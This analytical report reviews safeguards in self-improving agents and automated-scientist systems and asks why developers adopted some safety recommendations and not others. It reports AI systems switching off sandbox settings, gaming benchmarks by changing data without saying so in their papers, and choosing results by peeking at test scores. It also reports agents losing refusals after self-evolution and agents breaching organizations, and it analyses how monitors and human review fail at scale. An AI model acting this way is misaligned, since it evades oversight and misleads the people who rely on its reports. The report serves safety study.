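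### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help to detect flaws in an automated scientist's papers. For each of four flaws, they collected 200 research projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, half of which had the flaw. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each project had the flaw, using either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

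| Flaw | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaked into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Result chosen after seeing test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Leaked test data became much easier to find, as expected for a fault in the code. But Luo and colleagues had planted many of these faults, because the systems seldom or never leaked data by themselves, and a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one. The auditor also had a description of the flaw it was looking for.

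With everything available, the auditor caught 78.3 per cent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. If 10 of 100 projects were flawed, the auditor would flag about 8 of them and 27 sound projects, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in a dataset, so no valid method should score much above 80 or 70 per cent respectively. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs and 97.48 per cent in a fourth. It had used a small part of the supplied data or made up its own, without looking at the test answers. Its papers did not always mention this change, but the logs and code recorded it.

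Researchers also tested how each system picks its best experiment. They took five finished experiments and swapped the test scores so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 chose that experiment in 49 per cent of 200 trials, but had never chosen it before the swap. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10 per cent of trials, up from 1 per cent before the swap. Both systems could see test scores while they were still choosing what to pursue, and choosing by those scores makes the final result look better than it is. Withholding the test data until the end, as Hyperagents and Infinity Machine later did, prevents a system from choosing this way.

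Of the work covered here, the study comes closest to a controlled test of inspecting logs afterward. It concerns flawed research rather than harm. Because a language model did the inspecting, the study doesn't establish how well people would do with the same logs.

### Reading everything or only the finalists

The earlier estimates for human review assume that a reviewer takes 30 minutes to read one change to the Darwin Gödel Machine and one minute to read a FunSearch program. None of these studies measured how long a safety review takes.

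A reviewer who waits for the finalists has much less to read. For FunSearch, we assume the finalists are the 100 best programs. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, we assume a lineage of ten, because reading the best agent also means reading the changes it inherited.

| Run | Read everything | Read the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 80 changes at 30 minutes | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| FunSearch, 1,000,000 programs at 1 minute | about 16,700 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |

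The assumed reading times would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Reading the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes at two hours each would take 160 hours, which is full-time work for two people over its two-week run. Reading FunSearch's programs at 15 seconds each would still take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

Reviewing only the finalists protects people who use the result, but not the computer that runs the search. By the time a person reviews the best agent, the other 70 changes have already run, and those agents could use a shell. This matters less for FunSearch if its evaluator runs in a sandbox. So it makes sense to approve every change in a small run of self-modifying agents, and to use a sandbox and review the finalists in a large code search.

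An automatic check could reduce how much a person has to read, as Sheth and colleagues suggested with their layered monitoring. Suppose 4 of the 80 changes were harmful and the check performed as well as Luo and colleagues' auditor, which is only a stand-in because it looked for research flaws. The check would flag about 26 changes, including 3 of the harmful ones. A person who read only the flagged changes would read for 13 hours instead of 40 and would probably miss one harmful change.

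If one in a thousand programs in the FunSearch run were harmful, the check would flag about 300,000 programs, nearly all of them harmless, and reading them would take 5,000 hours. If the check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless programs instead of 30 per cent, the reading would take about 180 hours. For a large search, a monitor that seldom raises false alarms is therefore more useful than one that catches a few more harmful programs.

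### A written warning and a sandbox setting

Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, studied a program that uses a language model to improve code, including its own. They included a sandbox setting that the generated code could switch off and measured how often it did so in 10,000 attempted improvements. They then repeated the test with a written warning not to change the setting. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

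| Prompt | Attempts by GPT-4 | Attempts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.42% (0.31 to 0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07 to 0.21%) |
| Warning included | 0.46% (0.35 to 0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11 to 0.27%) |

The warning made no significant difference to either model. With only about 40 cases in each GPT-4 group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a reduction of more than about a third is unlikely. Zelikman and colleagues read the models' plans and found no malicious explanation. The comments typically gave efficiency as the reason.

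A rate of 0.42 per cent per attempt adds up over a long search. If it applied to each of 80 independent self-modifications, the chance of at least one such change would be 29 per cent. In a million attempts, there would be about 4,200. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the rates come from two models from 2023 and one program.

Selection can make a rare violation common. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce limits on how often a program could call the language model or the scoring function, most programs stayed within the limits at first. Programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the search selected them. An agent that switches off a sandbox to save time could gain a similar advantage.

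This experiment tested the warning but didn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented. The results support putting the setting where generated code can't reach it, which would have stopped all of these attempts, whatever caused them.

### Safety after self-improvement

Most tests of a model's safety take place before anyone builds an agent with it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents again after the agents had learned from their own work. They studied four things an agent can change: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the order in which it makes and combines requests to a model. The self-modifying agents in this comparison do not change their models' weights, so the other three matter most here.

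One experiment on memory used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on software problems for three rounds and condensed what it had learned into written strategies. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this work, and 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor produced working code.

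The model's weights didn't change during the run, and it had practised on ordinary software repairs. A safety test from before the run would therefore have been badly out of date after three rounds. This is good evidence for Sheth and colleagues' claim that safety judgements expire, though it doesn't confirm their explanation, which depends on novelty. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of adding a lot of technical text to the prompt.

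Improving the workflow had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, which searches for better workflows written as code, much as ADAS searches for better agents. After 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems, the refusal rate had dropped from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed answers. When the request was harmful, the most detailed answer could be the most harmful one.

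The tool experiment is relevant to Voyager and any other agent that stores programs for later use. Eight language models each did 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could create a tool in the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks went wrong: 34.5 per cent because the tool had a weakness, and 31 per cent because the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. Reviewing each program before it was stored would therefore have missed nearly half of these failures. The figures alone don't show that reuse made the agents less safe, since an agent that writes fresh code every time could make the same mistakes.

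An agent's safety can also change suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, Shao and colleagues asked the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers were stable until round 60 and then became much less safe, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to connect refunds with good ratings. In a separate set of 40 cases, researchers wrote similarly misleading experiences into the agents' memory. Seven models gave unsafe answers in 71.8 per cent of those cases on average, and in none when the memory was empty.

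Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each problem, most of them extra sentences in a prompt.

| Problem | Remedy | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Treat memories as references, not rules | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Misleading experiences | The same reminder | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
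| Workflow | Pay attention to safety when combining answers | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Malicious code from the internet | Assess safety first and refuse if unsafe | Malicious projects refused by Qwen3-235B | – | 7.28% | 69.0% |

The reminders about memory and workflow restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals, so they would not justify omitting a sandbox. A short round of safety training also had little effect on a model that had changed its own weights, raising its rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

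The instruction about outside code worked far better, and also far better than the 2023 experiment's warning about the sandbox. This may be partly because it asked for a specific judgement just before the agent packaged the code. It also had far more room to improve behaviour, because GPT-4 had already left the sandbox on in more than 99.5 per cent of attempts in the 2023 experiment. But even with the instruction, the agent let through almost a third of the malicious projects, or about 115 if it saw all 371 in the test set. Every project in that set was malicious, so the test didn't measure how many harmless ones the agent would also refuse.

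### Proposals that these experiments did not test

None of the six studies measured whether requiring a person's consent before each action prevents harm, or how much damage a sandbox prevents. For several other proposals, the studies have no results, even indirect ones. The table includes a possible experiment for each, and most would need only a disposable computer and some planted hazards.

| Proposed safeguard | Closest result in the six studies | A direct test |
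|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of actions | Paper quality in guided and unguided runs | Count harmful actions with and without a person's consent |
| Sandbox | Attempts to switch one off | Compare damage to a disposable computer with and without it |
| Filter for harmful tasks | OMNI's filter for boring tasks | Plant hazardous tasks and count how many the agent attempts and learns |
| Learned preference model | None | Train one model on safety judgements and another on general preference, then compare the results they keep |
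| Selective discovery and constrained exploration | None | Count forbidden results at different limits, and useful ones lost |
| Complexity budget | None | Plant faults in long and short programs and see how many reviewers find |
| Model-internal interpretability | None | Give one group of auditors access to the network's internals and compare the faults found |
| Layered monitoring | One automatic auditor for research flaws | Add a human second layer and measure missed faults and reading time |
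| Adaptive alignment | One round of safety training after self-training | Retrain at intervals during a run and repeat the same safety test |
| Safety checks on new tools | None, though Shao and colleagues proposed them | Scan tools on entry, on reuse or both, and compare failures |
| User licences and review boards | None | Compare misuse among licensed and unlicensed users |

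## Why some recommendations were not implemented

Several reasons may explain why developers did not implement many of the proposals. The stakes may have been too low to justify the effort. Human review may have conflicted with the claim that an agent works alone. Some methods did not exist, and some advice was vague or came too late. Publication may reward capability and require little on safety. Developers may also have used safeguards without reporting them. A competing explanation is that developers adopted only what improved their results or protected their own computers.

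Each explanation should predict which safeguards appear in which systems. A clear mismatch counts against an explanation, but a match supports it only weakly, because there are only about a dozen systems and several were built by the same circle of researchers.

### Reasons the developers gave

Developers rarely explain in their papers why they left out a safeguard. They more often explain why they limited a system or gave people a role in it.

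| Decision | Reason the developers gave |
|---|---|
| Voyager: leave safety constraints to people who build robots | Minecraft is harmless |
| Voyager: have people judge the building work | GPT-4 could not see images |
| OMNI-EPIC: use a robot with few movements | To save computation |
| Coscientist: withhold code and prompts | Safety |
| The AI Scientist: generate new ideas without waiting for reviews | To save time |
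| Google's Co-Scientist: search only approved drugs | Approved drugs can reach patients sooner |
| The AI Scientist-v2: withdraw the successful paper | Researchers had not settled how to treat such work |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: keep the search procedure fixed | Computing budget |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: don't let agents train new models | Computing cost and added complexity |

Four of the nine decisions saved time or computation, and only two concerned danger. Three of those four also happened to keep the system more limited, but the fourth, in The AI Scientist, removed a check.

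Developers give only one of the six explanations, low stakes, for their own systems. The claim that methods were missing comes from the people who proposed the safeguards. The other four are inferences from what the systems did. Developers may also have had reasons they didn't publish, since it is awkward to explain in a research paper what they neglected.

### Low stakes

One argument for omitting safeguards is that an agent in a video game can't hurt anyone, and even people who want more safety work accept part of it. Sheth and colleagues write in their 2026 revision that weaker guarantees may be acceptable in games and art. Hughes and colleagues observed in 2024 that the leading open-ended systems, including Voyager, still operated in narrow simulations. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed within "safe research boundaries". They credit both the limited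 abilities of current models and protections such as sandboxing, but don't say how much each contributed.

If low stakes explain the gaps, safeguards should become more common as systems come closer to causing real damage. Voyager, which had almost no safeguards, and the chemistry agents, which screened for danger or had their code withheld, fit this prediction. The systems in between don't fit it well. The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine both ran generated code on real computers, but only the Darwin Gödel Machine team reports isolating all of it. A fault in AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule could disrupt Google's data centres, yet the public accounts describe no safety review, though Google may have carried one out.

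Minecraft is harmless, but the argument does not extend to the program that controls the character, because that program runs outside the game. A developer could reasonably defend a short experiment on a spare machine by saying that people run unfamiliar software all the time and that GPT-4 was unlikely to write anything destructive. That defence is less convincing for code that thousands of strangers may download and run on computers that hold their own files.

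Weak models also offer only temporary protection, because anyone can replace the model and keep the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent for software repairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ran the best version's code unchanged with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 59.5 per cent of 200 tasks, compared with 19 per cent for their original agent on the same newer model. They did the test to show that the improvements carry over, but the result also means that a released agent can become more capable without further search.

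*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) found that OpenAI's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported similar breaches from misconfigured evaluations. These cases are only indirectly relevant to the research prototypes, because the companies were testing much stronger models on hacking. The prototypes used models from 2023 to 2025 to play games, write papers or repair software.

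### The claim to work without people

If a person approves every step, it is harder to claim that an agent works by itself. Wang and colleagues use the phrase "without human intervention" in Voyager's abstract, introduction, method and conclusion. They also treat an earlier Minecraft agent's need for additional human interaction as a drawback. Zhang and colleagues begin their paper by complaining that AI development still depends heavily on human intervention and that this slows it down.

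This explanation applies only to safeguards that interrupt a run, not to sandboxes or to reading logs afterwards. If it is correct, systems presented as assistants will require approval before they act, and those presented as autonomous will not.

Voyager, OMNI-EPIC, The AI Scientist, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine all ran their cycles without waiting for human input. Google presented Co-Scientist as a partner for scientists, and experts chose which of its hypotheses to test. Agent Laboratory could run with or without human involvement, and the second option was called autonomous mode. The AI Scientist-v2's developers chose ideas and papers by hand but kept people out of the part they called fully autonomous.

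The amount of review required could explain the same pattern, since nobody can approve a million FunSearch programs. But the Darwin Gödel Machine made only 80 changes, few enough for a person to approve, so workload alone doesn't explain the lack of human approval there. Waiting for a reviewer would still have lengthened the run.

However, a team can require human approval and still measure autonomy. It could let a reviewer reject changes only on safety grounds, write those grounds down in advance and publish every rejection. If the reviewer rejected nothing, the agent would have produced the same results without review, only faster. After 80 changes with no rejections, the paper could also report that this reviewer's true rejection rate is probably below 4 per cent, provided that later changes resemble earlier ones. If the reviewer rejected three changes, readers could examine them and judge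 how much help the agent had received.

A reviewer might also improve the score by rejecting a poor change and falsely citing safety as the reason. Publishing the rejected changes would make this easier to notice. The conflict between review and autonomy is therefore manageable, and no developer in this comparison gives it as a reason for omitting approval.

### Methods that did not exist

Some proposals required tools that did not exist. Hughes and colleagues write that understanding an open-ended system through interpretability would take a "formidable" effort in every new domain. They hope for automated tools but point out that, because an open-ended system can produce anything, a tool that explains everything it produces would have to be able to explain anything. They also call it an open problem to direct such a system towards an objective without making it less open-ended.

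In the 2026 revision, Sheth and colleagues describe the entries on their own list as research directions rather than complete solutions. They write that existing ways to update a model's alignment suit tasks with clear boundaries.

A lack of methods does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because many developers also skipped measures that were ready. It could explain why none of the papers on these systems reports model-internal interpretability, adaptive alignment or a complexity budget used for safety. But ChemCrow had a tool that screened for hazardous chemicals, and a program that waits for a person to press a key takes a few lines of code. Containers were standard software long before 2023, yet an AI Scientist release runs directly on the user's computer.

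Limited access to the models was also an obstacle to interpretability. Voyager's developers could only exchange text with GPT-4, and Zhang and colleagues also reached their models through the providers' interfaces. An open model would have allowed internal analysis but performed much worse. Wang and colleagues wrote that open-source models could not match GPT-4 at writing code. Even GPT-3.5 did far worse than GPT-4. Voyager obtained 63 different items with GPT-4 writing the code, 5.7 times as many as with GPT-3.5.

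Some teams did have access to their models' weights. The AI Scientist's developers ran it on two open-weight models, and Google built Co-Scientist on its own Gemini models. These teams could have tried existing interpretability tools on a few decisions, such as why a model rated an idea as novel. They would probably have learned little about safety, because the tools were still limited. It was therefore fair not to make interpretability a condition for running the system, but teams can't expect progress without trying. Hughes and colleagues argue that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness together because the right safety method may depend on how the system works.

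### Vague or late advice

Voyager, OMNI and FunSearch appeared before anyone had published a concrete list of measures, so their developers had none to follow. The AI Scientist-v2 came out two months after the first version of Sheth and colleagues' paper, which left little time to redesign the system.

The timing of the advice was not decisive, since later systems did not always have more safeguards than earlier ones. In 2023, before the advice appeared, ChemCrow's developers were already screening requests and FunSearch's developers presumably had a sandbox. In 2025, after it appeared, the main text of the AI Scientist-v2 paper mentioned no sandbox.

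The Darwin Gödel Machine is a better test, because its developers had read the advice. Their first version appeared three months after Sheth and colleagues' February paper. In 2025, NeurIPS told authors that they generally did not need to compare their work with papers from after 1 March, so the February paper was too early to be exempt. The team also had time to repeat a run with a person approving the changes, since one run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues describe the fees for using the language models as significant, so expense is a better explanation here than lack of time.

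Zhang and colleagues cite Sheth and colleagues when warning that repeated changes could make an agent's logic impossible to interpret, and the 2020 paper by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman when explaining why they want to raise awareness of the risks. They cite no one in the paragraph that lists their safeguards. They seem to have drawn their reasons for concern from the safety papers and their safeguards from ordinary engineering.

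Recommendations went unimplemented more often because they were vague than because they came late. The proposal for a complexity budget for safety gave no unit of complexity, and nobody built one. Selective discovery was described only as a benchmark, and few developers tried to make it a working part of an agent. Developers adopted sandboxes and time limits, which any programmer can specify exactly, much more often.

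Vagueness is a weaker excuse for the people who made the proposals, however. Clune co-wrote the 2020 paper and helped to build OMNI, OMNI-EPIC, both versions of The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine. These projects gave him and his colleagues several chances to make the proposals specific. They developed a learned judge of interestingness in some detail, which improved the search, but left a learned judge of safety to future work.

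### What the conferences asked for

Researchers write papers partly to satisfy reviewers. If reviewers look for higher scores and don't ask how a team contained its agent, the team has good reason to spend its time on another benchmark. How much this explains why teams left out recommended safeguards depends on what the main conferences required.

NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements and an ethics review process in 2020. In 2021 it added a checklist that covers responsible research more widely. By 2025 its requirements differed from those of ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

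| Conference | What authors had to provide | Extra space |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | A checklist, but no separate section on broader impact | None for a discussion in the main text |
| ICML 2025 | An impact statement, for which a stock text was often enough | Outside the page limit |
| ICLR 2025 | Agreement to a code of ethics, with an optional ethics statement | Up to one page outside the limit |

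ICML was the only one of the three to require a statement in every research paper. Authors whose work had only well-established consequences could copy two sentences that ICML supplied, declaring in the second that there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encouraged authors to consider whether they had more to add, because the statement would be visible if reviewers later flagged the paper for ethics review.

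The reviewing rules were also mild. Ethics reviewers at ICML could comment on a paper but not reject it, although the programme chairs could reject one in extreme cases. NeurIPS told its reviewers to "feel free to use" the checklist and to flag questionable papers. In 2023 ICLR's ethics review prioritised papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. This was a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it meant technical merit largely determined which papers got ethical scrutiny first.

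The content of the rules matters more than their strictness. In 2024 ICML asked authors whether they had discussed negative effects on society, such as disinformation and harm to privacy or fairness. NeurIPS asks researchers to add safeguards when they release models with a high risk of misuse. Its 2026 handbook also has a heading for harm caused by the research process, which is closer to what a runaway agent might do. But in their 2025 author instructions, the three conferences don't ask where generated code ran or whether a person could stop it, so a team could comply with all of them without describing any containment.

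Conferences can enforce disclosure. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to explain any significant use of language models in their research or writing, and warned that it might reject papers without review if they didn't. The same instructions recommended but did not require an ethics statement, and ICLR has kept that policy for 2027. A conference could also require papers on agents to state where the generated code ran, which would take only one sentence.

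More questions might help, though the evidence is thin. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model commented on authors' answers to the checklist. Afterward, 35 survey respondents described specific changes to their papers, but the study could not establish that the assistant caused changes in the submissions, and 20 of 52 respondents complained that it was inaccurate. The checklist also covers far more than safety, so some of the changes may have concerned reproducibility or other topics.

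The Darwin Gödel Machine gave details about network access and rolling back changes only in its later version, in an optional ethics statement that refers to ICLR's code of ethics. Inviting a statement and allowing extra space for it may have been enough to elicit these details, although the team also had more time to write the later version.

Publication incentives are a good explanation for what researchers measured. On two benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues compared their system with a version without self-improvement and a version without the archive. Peer reviewers expect such comparisons because they show which parts of a system raise its score. A run with a human reviewer would have taken similar resources and probably would not have raised the score. The same incentives could explain why the Voyager and OMNI experiments did not measure harm. This is an inference, since no team reports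 dropping a safety experiment to please peer reviewers.

Conference rules explain adoption less well. They were the same for every team, so they don't by themselves explain why one team used containers and another left them to users. Page limits also don't prevent a team from using a sandbox. If the rules limited discussion of safety, announcements and journal articles should contain more of it than conference papers, but the evidence is mixed. Sakana AI described the Darwin Gödel Machine's web limits in its announcement, but the AI Scientist article in *Nature* left out the earlier admission about minimal sandboxing.

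### Safeguards that papers leave out

Some papers did not report safeguards that were in place, perhaps because researchers take routine security measures for granted.

If papers often left out safeguards that were in place, released code and later documents would reveal more safeguards than the papers did. They revealed FunSearch's sandbox and the Darwin Gödel Machine's network limits, but no additional safeguards for Voyager or The AI Scientist. Outside testers found that one of The AI Scientist's reported safeguards, its interestingness scores, had no visible effect.

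A team may have used a safeguard that its paper does not mention, and how likely this is depends on the safeguard. Suppose that 70 of 100 teams isolate generated code and that half of those 70 mention it in their papers. Of the 65 teams that do not mention it, 35, or 54 per cent, would still have used isolation. Now suppose that 5 of 100 teams examine their model's internals for signs of danger. Teams would want to publish such unusual work, so perhaps nine in ten of those that did it would report it. Of the teams that did not report it, only about one in 200 would have done it.

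These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic. Underreporting is a good explanation for missing sandboxes, process limits and internal security reviews, but not for missing preference models or interpretability studies, which would have been results worth reporting. It also can't explain the absence of prior approval in a system whose developers state that nobody intervened.

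Unreported safeguards may have protected the original team, but they don't help anyone who rebuilds the system from the paper. FunSearch's released program won't run until the user supplies a sandbox, but a short warning in the paper would have reached readers sooner.

### Safeguards that helped the developers

Hughes and colleagues argued that solving the safety problems would also make open-ended systems usable. Without direction, for example, a system that explores all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems. Their argument suggests a simpler explanation for why some safeguards were adopted and others were not, which is that developers adopted those that were useful to their own work. This explanation is testable only if "useful" means that a safeguard improved the system's results or protected the developers' computers.

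| Measure | Benefit to the developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Critic or evaluator | Better results | Every family of systems had one |
| Interestingness or novelty filter | Less wasted search | OMNI, OMNI-EPIC, The AI Scientist and ShinkaEvolve used one |
| Sandbox | Protected computers | FunSearch probably had one and the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but The AI Scientist had very little |
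| Human approval of each self-modification | None, and slower runs | Neither self-modifying agent of 2025 had it |
| Separate check for harmful ideas before experiments | None | The main papers on The AI Scientist describe none |
| Screening for hazardous chemicals | None | ChemCrow had it |
| Withholding code for safety reasons | None | Coscientist's developers did it |
| Withdrawing a successful paper | None | The AI Scientist-v2's developers did it |

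The account fits the first five rows, except for The AI Scientist's weak isolation. It also fits what developers were willing to pay for. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, which cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5, because their agent needed the better code GPT-4 produced. No team reports paying a comparable extra cost for a safeguard that did not improve its results.

The AI Scientist does not fit this account, because its developers did not use a sandbox even though one would have spared them the runaway programs and full storage. Perhaps setting up containers seemed like more trouble than stopping a faulty run by hand. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers already needed Docker for the coding benchmark, so isolation took them less extra work. If so, developers weighed a safeguard's benefit against the effort it required, and adopted it when the effort was small. This revised account is plausible,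 but it is an inference made after seeing the result.

The last three rows are clear exceptions. Refusing to help make a dangerous chemical doesn't improve the chemistry or protect a computer. Withholding code makes it harder for other researchers to build on the work, and withdrawing a paper gives up a publication. Concern for the developers' reputations is too broad an explanation, because almost any precaution can be good for a reputation. All three cases involved a danger or an obligation that people outside AI research already recognised, such as the misuse of chemicals or the integrity of peer review.

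Some safeguards serve both safety and the experiment, so their adoption doesn't show which one motivated the researchers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's limited network access protects other people's computers, but it could also protect the benchmark results. The benchmark's problems come from public software projects, and an agent with free access to the web might look up the published repairs. A measure that lowered the score would be a clearer sign of concern for safety. Zhang and colleagues write that benchmark gains are "necessary but insufficient" and discuss adding safety to what the search optimises, but in the search they ran, an agent's score depended only on how many coding tasks it solved.
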